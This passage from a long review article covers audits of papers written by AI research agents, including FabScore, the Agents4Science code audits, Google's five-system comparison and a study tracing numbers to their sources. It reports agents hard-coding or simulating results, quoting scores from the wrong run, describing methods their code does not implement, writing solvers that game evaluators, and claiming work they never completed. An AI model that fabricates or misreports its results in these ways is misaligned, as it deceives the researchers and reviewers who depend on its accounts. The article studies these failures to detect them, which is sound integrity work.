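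The result cases are the easiest to prevent. In about 177 of the 206, the correct value was already in a log or result file, and nobody had compared it with the paper. The agent found only about 21 by running the code and getting a different number, though running code may have helped with other verdicts, such as confirming claims or finding programs that crash.

### Three published cases

Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe one case of each type in detail.

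Submission 307, which the conference rejected, presented a method for finding anomalies in networks that change over time. It claimed a 15–30% improvement over existing methods on real datasets, measured by F1, a score lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. The repository contained no such comparison. The scores were typed into the program, with 0.85, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.65 labeled as the new method's. A comment nearby read "For demonstration, creating synthetic data". Hard-coded scores would normally count as experiment fabrication, but the paper had claimed to use real data, so this case counts as data fabrication under the rule about the earliest failure.

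In submission 220, a table gave a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% for a method called BiCA. The paper defined success as the share of trials in which the task was completed within a limited number of steps. The evaluation script instead added random variation to a fixed success rate of 0.85, without counting any trials. The "± 4.5" looks like the spread between real trials but presumably came from this variation. Rerunning the code would probably not have revealed the problem, since every new run would again give a value near 85%.

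The third paper, from FARS, reported a difference of about 10 percentage points in the true positive rate, the share of real cases that a test detects. The results file recorded 2.2 points for that setting. The agent found no result file that supported the 10-point figure for any variant in the study. A copying error from a neighboring row is therefore unlikely, but the figure's source is still unknown.

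### Why papers and claims rank differently

Ranking by the share of papers with at least one mismatch gives a different order from ranking by the share of mismatched claims. The first and third columns of figures below come from the team, and the other two are calculated from its numbers.

| Source | Papers with a mismatch | Claims per paper | Unverifiable claims | Mismatched claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
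| AI Scientist | 43.3% (13 of 30) | 42 | 3.6% | 13.9% |
| MLR-Agent | 50.0% (15 of 30) | 18 | 7.4% | 50.9% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 59.3% (16 of 27) | 90 | 68.5% | 11.7% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 81.5% (22 of 27) | 51 | 16.5% | 53.6% |
| FARS | 10.0% (3 of 30) | 45 | 1.7% | 0.4% |

Accepted conference papers have the second-highest share of papers with at least one mismatch, but the second-lowest share of mismatched claims. This is partly because they are longer. A paper with ninety claims is more likely to contain at least one mismatch than a paper with eighteen, even if each claim is equally reliable.

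The unverifiable claims also lower the accepted papers' claim rate, because they count in the total but cannot count as mismatches. Accepted papers account for about five-sixths of all unverifiable claims in the study. Among only the claims that FabScore could settle, 37% of those in accepted papers were mismatched, compared with 64% in rejected papers, 55% for MLR-Agent and 14% for the AI Scientist. The 11.7% is therefore a poor measure of how reliable the accepted papers are. A few papers with very large tables and no matching code could account for many of the unverifiable claims, but the team does not give figures for individual papers.

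The third reason is that mismatches cluster. MLR-Agent's fifteen affected papers contain about 270 mismatches, or eighteen each, which is also the average number of claims in an MLR-Agent paper. Unless the affected papers made unusually many claims, nearly every number in them was wrong, while the other fifteen papers had no detected mismatches. A simulated experiment that fills every table in a paper would produce this pattern. The AI Scientist's errors were more scattered. Its thirteen affected papers had about fourteen mismatches each, out of an average of 42 claims.

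Because of this clustering, the overall figure of 21.2% depends heavily on which papers were sampled. The 27 rejected papers accounted for a fifth of the claims and half of the mismatches. With fewer of them, or with more papers from FARS, the overall rate would have been much lower. The rates for each source are more useful, although samples of 27 or 30 papers leave wide margins of error. For accepted papers, 16 of 27 is consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 78%.

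The rates for the older systems are broadly in line with earlier audits. Beel and colleagues found wrong numbers in four of seven AI Scientist manuscripts, which is too small a sample for the difference from 13 of 30 to be meaningful. Their manuscripts were also about film ratings, while those in the team's human check are mostly about removing noise from data and about "grokking", a network's sudden improvement late in training. For MLR-Agent, 15 of 30 is lower than the eight in ten that MLR-Bench reported, but the newer sample covers more tasks and includes papers made with other coding agents, and LLM judges made the older count.

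Chen, Zhao and colleagues see a link between mismatches and rejection. The evidence is weak when counted by paper. If acceptance had nothing to do with mismatches, a gap as large as the one between 16 of 27 and 22 of 27 papers would still arise by chance about one time in seven. The gap is larger when counted by claim, but claims from the same paper are not independent evidence.

FARS had only five or six mismatches among 1,352 claims. The team suggests that better models and a more elaborate architecture may explain this, but its own comparison of the systems lists the model behind FARS as unknown. FabScore could verify 97.9% of the claims from the files FARS left, so few went unchecked because of missing code. The result is encouraging, but thirty papers chosen in an unknown way can't establish a rate, and three in thirty is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

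### What the conference's AI reviewers noticed

Three AI models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, had already reviewed the 38 conference papers with mismatches. The FabScore team checked whether those reviews had criticized the same claims, and found that they had in 142 of 1,027 mismatches (13.8%). The reviews had criticized the claims in 51.9% of data mismatches, 32.5% of result mismatches and 10.2% of experiment mismatches, which were by far the most common type.

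Of the 49 reviews that identified a problem, 31 (63.3%) did so from a contradiction within the paper. In one example from Bianchi and colleagues, the text gave R² as 0.0148 and a table gave it as 0.005. Only two of the 49 reviews identified a conflict between the text and the code. This is not surprising, because the organizers say that reviewers scored submissions by conference guidelines and don't mention asking them to inspect a repository.

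The 13.8% figure probably understates how well the reviewers did. A claim counted as covered only if a review criticized that specific claim. A reviewer who distrusted a whole experiment but named only two of its numbers would get credit for two claims out of perhaps fifty. The team does not say in how many of the 38 papers the reviewers found at least one problem, which would be a fairer test.

Some AI reviewers were also far too generous. Gemini gave submissions an average score of 4.23 out of 6, while GPT-5 gave 2.30. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", but the human expert who read it suspected that experiments on some datasets were never finished, or that the paper presented only favorable results.

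### How reliable the verdicts are

To test the method, the team drew thirty of the 144 papers at random within each source and ran FabScore on them with two different coding agents. Two of six human experts independently examined each detected mismatch, then agreed on a verdict.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatches detected | 144 | 337 |
| Confirmed by the experts | 142 | 270 |
| Precision | 98.6% | 80.1% |
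| Correct type, among those confirmed | 83.8% | 92.2% |

Claude Code's precision, the share of detected mismatches that are real, was so high that false alarms can explain very little of the 21.2%. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, raised 67 false alarms. In 54 of them, it reported an experiment fabrication where the experts saw too little evidence to decide. The method's reliability therefore depends on the agent that runs it, and the 98.6% figure applies only to one agent with one model. The experts saw FabScore's explanations while judging, which may have made them more likely to agree.

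The team did not measure recall, the share of all real mismatches that FabScore finds, because experts would have had to search every paper for everything wrong in it. But recall seems to have been low. In the same thirty papers, the experts confirmed 270 of the mismatches Codex found and 142 of those Claude Code found. Unless Codex divided the papers into more claims, Claude Code missed almost half of the mismatches that Codex found, and perhaps more. So 21.2% is probably a minimum for these papers. Nobody checked a sample of the "verified" claims, so some of the 50.0% marked "verified" may be wrong.

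The counts for each type of mismatch are less certain than the total. In 18 of the 142 confirmed cases, Claude Code reported a fabricated result, but the experts found that the experiment itself did not match the paper. Claude Code had noticed that a number disagreed with a log and had not looked further into the code. Result fabrications make up only 14% of all mismatches in the study, so 18 such mistakes are a lot, and the true number of result fabrications may be well below 206.

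The reasons for the mismatches are even weaker evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the explanations for the mismatches, helped draw up the list of common reasons, and then sorted the mismatches into that list. For the sorting, it received only the claim and the explanation, not the code. The team reports no human check of this step. The large percentages are probably roughly right, because simulated values are usually easy to distinguish from a wrong formula, but small ones such as 3.8% and 3.5% mean little.

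A mismatch in the conference papers can't be blamed on an AI agent alone, because people helped to write them. A person may have typed in a placeholder, miscopied a table or uploaded the wrong version of the code. Authors had to state how much of each stage AI did, and their estimates may be inaccurate. Bianchi and colleagues report that AI did at least 95% of the work at all four stages in 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. In more than 40% of submissions, humans did most of the work in at least one stage. FabScore also had no comparison group of papers written entirely by people.

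Readers can look up any verdict they doubt. The team has released its code, and the *FabScore* repository links to the interface the experts used to examine the papers.

### Stanford's audits of the same conference

The organizers also had the submitted code audited. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions*, on a Stanford website, lists the submissions with their review scores and the result of an "agentic audit on the submitted codebase". The auditor was an earlier version of Claude Code than the one FabScore used, and its reports grade each submission's risk from low to critical. This is presumably the code audit that Trehan and Chopra's accepted paper passed.

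Two of the reports are dated October 14, 2025, eight days before the conference. Bianchi and colleagues do not mention the audits in their account of how they chose papers, so it is unclear whether a bad result could keep a paper out.

Submission 295, on finding new catalysts with a language model, received a critical grade. The paper reported that 82% of its candidate materials were stable. Such a figure requires density functional theory (DFT), which calculates the energies of materials from quantum mechanics. According to Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), the program drew the energies at random, under the comment "Mock DFT results for demonstration". The paper also claimed more than 250 candidates from GPT-4, but without an access key for the model, the program returned three fixed candidates. The data files for the figures contained precise values that no part of the code could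 have produced. Claude Code concluded that the results came from elsewhere and recommended asking the authors for the real code.

That conclusion is well supported, but one of the arguments for it is not. Claude Code took the fact that the program loads a mathematical library only in its last lines as a sign that nobody had ever run the program. But if someone runs the file directly, those lines load the library before the program needs it.

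The *Code Audit Report* on submission 284, a study of whether made-up papers can fool AI reviewers, contains a more serious error. Claude Code rated the submission high-risk for two main reasons. The first, a fair objection, was that it included no results, only a link to an anonymous website. The second was that its code called models such as GPT-5 and o4-mini, which Claude Code treated as nonexistent because its knowledge was out of date. The conference itself was using GPT-5 as a reviewer. Similarly, the report on submission 157 is dated October 2024, a year too early.

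The grades also mix different kinds of problem. Submission 213, on investment in office buildings, was graded high risk because of an error in its evaluation code, an incomplete data file and missing outputs. Submission 197 was graded medium risk because running it required paid access to a model and some experimental data was missing, though the code seemed to work. Submission 325, one of the accepted papers, was also graded medium risk. Its results appeared to be computed, but the program used mock verifiers instead of real ones, which is much closer to a mismatch between paper and code than the problems in submission 197. Submission 53 was graded low risk because its code appeared to reproduce the reported statistics.

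Some reports also contain an easily misread line on "agent reproducibility". In the report on submission 53, the label refers to the authors' documentation of how they used AI agents. A submission can therefore have this label and still have unreliable results, as submission 213 does.

The audits support FabScore's finding that some submissions contained random or mock values instead of real calculations, but they don't confirm it independently, because both audits relied on versions of Claude Code reading the same authors' files. People also checked the mismatches FabScore detected in a sample of papers, while the conference published its grades without any comparable estimate of their accuracy. The grades are useful for deciding which repositories to open first, and readers can check the more serious accusations directly using the lines of code quoted in the reports.

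## Five systems on the same tasks: mismatches traced to their source

The systems in FabScore worked on different topics, and the language model behind one of them is unknown, so the differences in their rates may have little to do with how the systems are built. Meng and colleagues at Google Cloud AI Research removed much of this uncertainty in an audit from May 2026. They gave five systems the same five problems, three times each, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro for all the programming and writing, which produced 75 papers, fifteen per system. They then looked for the cause of each failure, and often found the step at which a paper stopped matching its code.

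The five systems are the AI Scientist-v2, AutoResearchClaw, DeepScientist, AI-Researcher and the team's own ScientistOne. AutoResearchClaw is the 23-stage pipeline mentioned earlier (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). DeepScientist is a single agent with separate instructions for coding and writing, while AI-Researcher divides the literature search, coding and writing among several agents. ScientistOne ties each claim to evidence before it writes the paper.

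The five problems come from computer systems research. In Cloudcast, a program must find cheap routes for copying data between cloud providers. In Prism, it must fit several language models onto a set of graphics processors. The other three concern balancing the load within one large model, rearranging a database table so that a language model can reuse earlier computation (LLM-SQL), and scheduling database transactions. Each AI system submits a program, called a solver, and an official evaluator gives it a single score. This makes auditing easier than in most of the earlier studies, because anyone with the solver and the evaluator can determine the correct score.

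### What the auditors checked

*Score verification* compares the main score in a paper with a new run of the submitted solver. A language model extracts the score from the paper. The auditors run the evaluator five times to see how much its scores vary by chance, and they accept a relative difference of up to max(1%, 3σ/|mean|), where σ is the standard deviation of the repeated scores. If the runs average 200 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then 3σ/|mean| is 0.75%, so the 1% minimum applies and a reported score from 198 to 202 passes. With a standard deviation of 2, the tolerance widens to 3%.

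The Google team's check omits the load-balancing problem because that problem's score includes running time, which depends on the hardware. That leaves twelve papers per system. The check covers only the main score in each paper, whereas FabScore covered about 48 claims per paper. A paper with a table of invented ablation results could therefore pass this check as long as its main score was right.

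*Method-code alignment* tests whether the method section describes the algorithm in the submitted code. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also wrote the papers and the programs, compares the section with the code several times independently, and the majority verdict counts. Two other checks look for citations of nonexistent papers and for solvers that break the rules of the task.

| System | Main score confirmed | Method section matches code |
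|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

Nearly all of DeepScientist's scores held up, but two-thirds of its method sections did not match the code. The two checks have little in common because a model can copy a score from a result file without understanding the program that produced it, but needs that understanding to write an accurate method section.

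### Where the wrong scores came from

All 18 score failures occurred in the four systems the team had not built. A failure does not always mean the paper was wrong, since the new run can also go wrong. The last column of this table is an inference from the causes Meng and colleagues describe.

| What went wrong | System | Papers | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score taken from another phase of the search | AI Scientist-v2 | 4 | Paper |
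| Tuning skipped during the new run | AI Scientist-v2 | 2 | Audit |
| Cost in dollars reported instead of the official score | AI Scientist-v2 | 1 | Paper |
| Missing files, a modified evaluator, noise and others | AutoResearchClaw | 7 | Mixed |
| Cost presented as a benefit | DeepScientist | 1 | Paper |
| Difference of 1–4% | AI-Researcher | 2 | Unclear |
| No score in the paper | AI-Researcher | 1 | Paper |

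The clearest case of a score from the wrong phase is an AI Scientist-v2 run on Prism. The system's chosen solution scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39. The auditors found 25.39 in the summary of the ablation runs, where it was the measured score of a program that the system had not submitted.

The pipeline made this mistake easy because the chosen solution came from the first two phases of the search, while the writing model received summaries of all four and could take a score from any of them. Luo and colleagues had already found that this system favors experiments with good scores when selecting which to report. The later summaries are useful for an ordinary machine-learning paper, which should report the scores from its main experiments and ablations. The design causes more trouble on tasks where one submitted program has one official score.

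Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking and say the writing model selects the most favorable score. In the other three cases, the reported score was 56% too high, 17% too high and 4.7% too low. The low one was also on Prism, where higher scores are better, so the model understated the system's result, which it would not have done if it always chose the best available number. The evidence is good that all four papers used a number from the wrong program, but weaker that the model chose those numbers because they were favorable.

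Two other AI Scientist-v2 papers may have been right. Their solvers had a tuning loop that tried different settings, but it ran only if a certain environment variable (a value that a program reads from the computer it runs on) was absent. The variable was absent during the search and present during the audit, so the audit's run skipped the tuning. One of these solvers scored 26.26 with tuning and 22.34 without it. The variable's name, _ADRS_EVAL_GUARD, suggests that it came from evaluation code that the auditors had added to the system's starting program. If so, the papers correctly reported what the system had measured. The audit's appendix still lists both cases as confirmed errors by the agent.

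AutoResearchClaw's failures are harder to classify. The system plans its programs as several files before it receives the requirement that the task accepts only one. Five of its fifteen solvers depended on helper files left in the original folder, so they crashed when the auditors ran the main file alone. The evaluator then assigned a fallback score, which differed from the one in the paper. These crashes show that the submissions were incomplete, which matters to anyone trying to reproduce the work, but not whether the reported scores were right. The auditors trace other failures to a modified copy of the Cloudcast evaluator that comes with AutoResearchClaw, and to random variation of 2–3% in the transaction scheduling scores.

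Some of AutoResearchClaw's numbers were wrong however they are interpreted. Scores on LLM-SQL run from 0 to 1, but one paper reported 1,538,006.69. The system had presented an internal quantity, a sum of squared lengths of reusable text, as the official score. The paper was internally consistent, since it reported a baseline of 1,537,927.99 on the same scale, and its claimed improvement was about 0.005%. Another paper reported 12.74 on Prism although the submitted code scores 26.24, so the error made the system look much worse than it was. A third reported 0.0 and attributed it to the solver's failure to connect to the evaluator. The audit counts this as an error too, although it looks like an honest account of a failed experiment.

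Only five of AutoResearchClaw's twelve scores were confirmed, which is surprising because the system has a safeguard against invented numbers. Liu and colleagues describe a registry of every value the experiments produced, and the system rejects a draft if its abstract or results contain a number from anywhere else. But the registry only compares a paper with the system's own runs. If the program had logged 1,538,006.69, that figure would have passed. Liu and colleagues report a similar case from their own tests, in which eight cross-validation methods all produced zeros. The draft passed because the zeros were real measurements, though uninformative ones. The audited version of AutoResearchClaw dates from April 2026, a month before the paper that describes the system, so its registry may have worked somewhat differently.

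DeepScientist's only failure in the table was a Cloudcast paper that labeled transfer cost as "utility" and presented higher values as better. Meng and colleagues give two accounts of the effect that are hard to reconcile. In their main text, they say the error makes the baseline's 1035.1 look like the best result when it is the worst. In their appendix, they say it makes a result worse than the baseline look like an improvement. The paper is wrong in both accounts, but only in the second would the error make DeepScientist look better than it was.

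Including the load-balancing papers, the auditors count 13 cases in which the paper and the new run simply give different values. Nine of these gaps are below 5%, and all nine favor the system. Selection can produce this pattern without any misreporting. Each system could try up to twenty versions of its solver, and the version with the highest score probably owes part of that score to luck, so a later run will usually score lower. Repeating the evaluation five times measures the noise in one version's score, but it doesn't correct for the choice among twenty. If selection is the cause, scoring the chosen version again before writing the paper would remove most of the bias.

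At least nine of the 18 failures are clearly errors in the papers. These are the seven marked that way in the table and AutoResearchClaw's 1,538,006.69 and 12.74. Counting only these nine, the four systems got about one in five of their main scores wrong, compared with almost two in five in the published results.

### Describing a program from its results

Only three of AutoResearchClaw's fifteen method sections matched the code. Meng and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the pipeline's layout. Stages 10 to 13 write, run and repair the program, and stages 16 to 23 produce the paper, but the two groups share no description of the algorithm. The writing model never receives the solver's logic, so it makes up a name for the algorithm and a plausible account of how it works.

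One paper on transaction scheduling introduced STAR, a method that was supposed to detect conflicts between transactions with a compact binary code, estimate costs without running the full simulation, and space out the transactions most likely to conflict. The program instead detects conflicts with ordinary Python sets, runs the full simulator at every step, and groups certain transactions together. The reported score of 3,311 was only about 3% above the average of 3,214 in the new runs, just outside the tolerance. Someone who ran the code and got nearly the same score might well conclude that the paper was sound.

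A Prism paper presented a rejected variant, "without symbiosis", as the final method, but the code runs the version with symbiosis. This is an easy mistake for a writing model that has the names of the variants but no information about which one the program uses.

The number registry doesn't help here because it doesn't check descriptions. At the coding stage, Liu and colleagues require a program labeled with the name of a known algorithm to contain that algorithm's essential parts, but their list of stages includes no later comparison between the finished method section and the code. In their own evaluation, when AutoResearchClaw worked without human help, LLM judges gave its programs 0.94 out of 1 for implementing the proposed methods correctly. If the code usually matches the plan but the paper doesn't match the code, the mismatch probably arises during the writing. The comparison is loose,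 though, because Liu and colleagues used different tasks and a different language model.

The missing helper files may be a second cause. In an appendix, Meng and colleagues call them the main cause of AutoResearchClaw's failures on both checks, although in the main text they blame the separation of the stages. A judge who sees only the main file will report a component as missing even if it exists in a file that the auditors did not collect. Missing files cannot explain STAR, where the code visibly does something else, or the paper with the swapped variants. They could explain some of the other findings, but the auditors do not say how many.

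Separating the writer from the programmer cannot fully explain the mismatches either. AI-Researcher also uses different agents for the two jobs, yet twelve of its fifteen papers aligned, compared with only five from DeepScientist, which uses a single agent for both. The information given to the writing model probably matters more than whether it also wrote the code. Giving AutoResearchClaw's writing model the solver and repeating the fifteen runs would test this directly, but the team reports no such experiment.

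### Three classes of findings

The auditors sorted 95 separate disagreements between method sections and code in 25 papers. AutoResearchClaw accounts for 47, DeepScientist for 31, AI-Researcher for 12 and ScientistOne for 5. The auditors left out the AI Scientist-v2 because its submitted files mixed the solver with tuning and record-keeping code, which the judges had counted against it.

In 49 findings, part of the described method was missing, incomplete or replaced with something trivial. For example, an AI-Researcher paper on Prism describes a search that starts from several orderings, but its code makes a single fixed pass.

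In 37 findings, the code used a different type of algorithm from the one described in the paper. One AI-Researcher paper described iterated local search, but the program used simulated annealing, another standard search method. Several papers described using AI in ways that don't appear in the code. A DeepScientist paper described an "LLM-driven evolutionary search over 27 generations", but the submitted solver was a fixed procedure for balancing load.

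Claims of this last kind may be garbled rather than invented. The systems find their solvers by having a language model revise programs over many rounds, and the writing model could have described that search as if it were the solver. The method section would be just as wrong, but the error would come from something the system actually did, and clearer labels on the material might prevent it.

The remaining nine findings all come from AutoResearchClaw, and the auditors call them "deceptive dummy code". In five of them, the code raises a score without solving the task. In one LLM-SQL paper, for example, the solver returned an empty column order but rearranged the values internally to increase the score. In the other four, the program picks one of several solvers based on an environment variable, although the paper describes a single algorithm.

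The files can't establish that "deceptive" is the right word, at least for those four. AutoResearchClaw saves its results separately for each experimental condition, and researchers often run such comparisons with one program that switches between conditions. The papers should have explained the switch, but one left over from the experiments would look the same to an auditor as one meant to mislead.

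### How far the ranking holds

The Google team that designed the audit also built the winning system, ScientistOne, which checks its own drafts for much the same faults before it finishes them. This is a sensible design, but it means the audit measures what ScientistOne was built to achieve. AutoResearchClaw also came first on a benchmark made by its own developers, Liu and colleagues. They gave it an overall score of 0.60 without human help and gave the AI Scientist-v2 0.42, with both running on the same language model. In the Google team's audit, the two systems tied on score verification.

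The samples are also too small to separate the best systems. If ScientistOne and AI-Researcher described their code equally well, a gap at least as large as theirs (14 versus 12 papers out of 15) would still occur by chance more than half the time. A system with 12 correct scores out of 12 could have a true rate as low as about 74%.

The adaptation to unfamiliar tasks probably hurt some systems more than others. The AI Scientist-v2 is built to train neural networks, and at first it did so in most runs instead of working on the assigned problem. Meng and colleagues had to rewrite the goals of all four search phases and change prompts in 14 places. They also added a rule that picks the highest-scoring solver, but the writing step still used the solver that a language model had picked, and in all fifteen runs the two were different algorithms. They did not regenerate the papers after adding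 the rule. They advise leaving the AI Scientist-v2 out of comparisons on alignment, and its result of 5 out of 15 should not be cited as a measure of how well it describes its code.

There is little other evidence on that question. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the manuscript that had passed workshop review, they found its description of the central method unclear and possibly misleading. Readers could think that the new penalty applied to the network's hidden states (its internal memory), but the code applied it to the representations of the input. They also found that one of the paper's figures contradicted one of its claims. Humans had selected this manuscript, so a typical one may be worse.

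Human reviewers confirmed every score failure, but they checked only a sample of the alignment verdicts, and the team does not report how often the reviewers agreed with the model. The check for broken rules, which also relied on majority votes by Gemini 3.1 Pro, gives some idea of how noisy such verdicts are. Three systems independently wrote LLM-SQL solvers that use the same trick of moving values between columns to raise the score. A majority of the five votes flagged AI-Researcher's solver, but only two flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's. As the auditors point out, the published table therefore records a violation only for AI-Researcher. The same check cleared all fifteen AutoResearchClaw papers, including the three in which the alignment judges had found code that games the evaluator.

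The team's own publications contain a few mismatches of the kind it looks for. They state that every system matched or exceeded human experts on all five problems, but in their results table three of the five systems did worse than the experts on Cloudcast, and AutoResearchClaw also did worse on LLM-SQL. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), a blog post from July, gives "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" as an example of the grand descriptions that other systems attach to simple programs. The audit's main text quotes that phrase from the one misaligned paper by ScientistOne, the team's own system, while an appendix attributes it to AI-Researcher, on the same problem. The two systems run on the same model and might both have used the phrase, but the blog post omits ScientistOne's case. These mismatches don't affect the main results.

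A bigger concern is that the alignment figures differ between two versions of the work. An abstract on Google's research site, *Scientist One*, reports an audit of 60 papers from four systems, in which no baseline aligned in more than 2 of 15 papers and ScientistOne aligned in 7. In the audit of 75 papers, the lowest baseline reached 3 and ScientistOne reached 14. The team checked 830 ScientistOne citations in one version and 337 in the other, so the papers were probably not the same. The increase in alignment could come from better systems, more lenient judges or both. ScientistOne has the best alignment rate in both versions, but its rate doubled between them, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how often any of these systems describes its code correctly.

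## Real numbers in the wrong place: tracing 256 claims to their runs

The Google team could trace wrong scores to their source because each paper had a single official score. An ordinary research paper reports dozens or hundreds of numbers, and a wrong one could come from almost any file the agent left behind. In October 2026, Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced a sample of numbers by hand from the papers in *Into the Unknown*. In that study, nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen scientific papers, and only 21 of the 135 submissions passed an integrity check. Of the 53 numbers in the sample that lacked proper support, 47 appeared in the agents' files as the value of something else, such as a different run, model or measure.

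### What the integrity check faulted

An LLM judge running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had graded every submission four times against a list of yes-or-no criteria. The four gradings combine into 2,376 integrity verdicts, of which 469 were failures.

Most failures were on criteria that compare the paper with the work behind it. The judge found descriptions that did not match the code in 52% of cases, and numbers that did not trace back to recorded outputs in 38%. Failure rates were between 26% and 32% for three related criteria: disclosing what the agent had held fixed, following the method it had announced, and correctly describing which experiments it had run. The judge faulted hard-coded values in only 1% of cases, selective reporting in 5%, and dishonest treatment of baselines in 8%.

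The typical failure is a small mismatch between a paper and its code or logs. One paper reported 400 epochs, or passes through the training data, but the logs showed 320. Another reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. A third said that conditions had an "identical schedule" when their schedules differed, and a fourth described a model term that the final simulation never applied.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude from this pattern that the typical failure is misreported work and that overt cheating is rare. Two counts in *Into the Unknown* are less reassuring. The judge found false claims of completed work in 68 of the 135 submissions, and in 23 it found that the agent had developed its method using held-out data, which should be kept for the final test. The second count seems to conflict with the team's statement that submissions almost never failed the criteria for such leakage,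 though the two papers may group the criteria differently.

Hard-coded results turned up in only two submissions. In the FabScore audit, simulated or hard-coded values accounted for about a third of all mismatches. The agents in the newer benchmark were stronger, had no time limit and worked on powerful hardware, so they may have had less need for placeholders. The judge may also have missed some hard-coded results.

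The length of a run does not seem to have much effect on whether a submission passes the integrity check. Submissions that passed took a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 9.2 hours for those that failed, but the slowest agents were also among the weakest. The difference disappeared once the team allowed for differences between agents and between tasks.

### Where 53 unsupported numbers came from

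The judge's verdicts show that a paper failed, but not where its wrong numbers came from. To find out, the team labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions, one of which turned out to contain none that it could use. An annotator saw each number in its passage, next to the three best-matching entries from the agent's result files, and could open other files too. The annotator then chose one of four labels:

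- Traceable: a result file gives this value for the quantity the passage describes.
- Wrong source: the value occurs only for a different experiment, measure, run, dataset or statistic.
- Not found: nothing in the available files supports the value.
- Not a claim: the number is a setting, such as a threshold, or the software extracted it by mistake.

The annotators labeled 158 numbers traceable, 47 wrong source, 6 not found and 45 not a claim. Of the 211 numbers that were claims, a quarter were unsupported, and 89% of those had a wrong source. The sample deliberately overrepresented numbers that the team's own checking program had approved. After weighting to correct for this, 81% of the unsupported claims had a wrong source.

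The team gives one example of each recurring error.

| Error | In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the new method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different ablation run |
| Wrong model | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The baseline's fidelity, 0.99920 |
| Wrong average | A mean relative error over three seeds | The value for one seed, or the absolute error |
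| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control that uses raw input | 0.1437, for a variant with a learned encoder |
| Unrelated line | 1.57 times as many gates in a quantum circuit | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting given as a result | A result of 0.1000 for an encoder | A value in a training configuration |

Of the six numbers that were not found, some are quoted from earlier literature, some seem to be values that the agent calculated while writing and never saved, and some have no visible source. The team does not call any of them invented.

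The last two rows of the table point to a weakness in the split between 47 and 6. A gate count and a running time are unrelated, so the agent may well have made up the 1.57, and the timing line may match it by coincidence. An invented number would then be labeled "wrong source".

Such coincidences are very common in these files. To test its program, the team shifted 1,351 reported values by seven units in the last decimal place, turning 0.4583 into 0.4590, for example, and searched for the results. About 87% of these deliberately wrong values appeared somewhere in the same agent's files, and 72% still did when the search ignored large blocks of raw data. If invented numbers match as often, between 38 and 46 of the 53 unsupported numbers would probably have turned up even if agents had invented them all, which is close to the 47 that did.

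The content of the matches is better evidence of misattribution than their number. A coincidental match should usually be to something unrelated, like the timing line, whereas a baseline's fidelity reported as the new method's looks like a real mix-up. The team says that unrelated lines account for only a few cases, but it doesn't count the cases in each row, and in a folder full of similar experiments even a chance match can look related. The labels make it likely that misattribution is common in these papers, but they don't establish that it accounts for four in five unsupported numbers.

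The annotators did not check the programs that wrote the results files, so they would also have counted a simulated result as traceable if an agent had saved it to one. The judge's low count of hard-coded results is the only sign that such cases were rare.

The labels come mainly from one annotator, who labeled all 256 numbers. When this annotator relabeled 20 of them without seeing the earlier answers, only 15 labels stayed the same. Every change was toward "wrong source", so the first round was probably too generous to the agents. A second annotator labeled 48 numbers and agreed with the first on 45. Before that comparison, the first annotator had changed four labels that were found to break the written rules during a review with an AI assistant. Without those changes, the two would have agreed on 41. Both annotators are members of the team, and the first was present but silent while the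 second worked.

The sample covers a single benchmark in the computational sciences and excludes whole numbers, because most of those are counts, indices and years. The 81% therefore excludes the judge's typical cases, such as 400 epochs or ten seeds, as well as claims in words about experiments that never took place. An agent could report decimals accurately and still claim work it had not done.

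### A program that looks for the right source

Labeling by hand is slow, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a program that traces numbers automatically. It uses no language model and always gives the same answer for the same files. It extracts every number that has at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or scientific exponent, then compares each with the numbers in the agent's machine-written result files. It ignores the agent's notes, code and copies of the paper, since finding a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.

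The program starts by looking for the value. Let v be the number in the paper, d its number of decimal places, and u a number in a result file. The two match if

|λu − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

where λ is 1 for ordinary numbers. For percentages, the program tries both 1 and 100, so that 8.04% matches 0.0804. The inequality simply means that the file's number rounds to the paper's number. (The program adds a minute allowance for rounding errors in computer arithmetic.)

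Because so many wrong values also match, the program next compares the words around the two numbers. C is the set of meaningful words near the number in the paper. For running text, these come from the surrounding 160 characters, and for a table, from the row label, column heading and caption. E is the set of words attached to the number in the file, including its labels and the name of the file. The context score is

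s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

|C ∩ E| is the number of words the two sets share, |C ∪ E| is the number of distinct words in the two sets combined, and |C| is the number of words in C. Suppose the passage has ten meaningful words, the file entry has five, and they share four. Together they contain eleven distinct words, so s = 4 / (√11 × √10), or about 0.38. A long entry full of general terms scores lower because it enlarges |C ∪ E|.

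The program computes s for every matching entry and keeps the highest value, S. It skips bulk data, such as lists of more than twenty numbers, because summary results rarely come from it. If no other entry matches, S is 0.

A high S could still be luck, especially in a file with many similar numbers under similar labels. The program therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are wrong values close to the reported one:

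v + k × 10^(−d), with k = ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8 and ±10

It keeps the passage the same and calculates S for each decoy. If n is the number of decoys that score at least as high as the real value, then

p = (1 + n) / 11

A small p means the reported value fits its passage better than the neighboring decoy values do. If no decoy fits at least as well, p is 1/11, or about 0.09, and a single decoy that does raises it to 2/11, or about 0.18.

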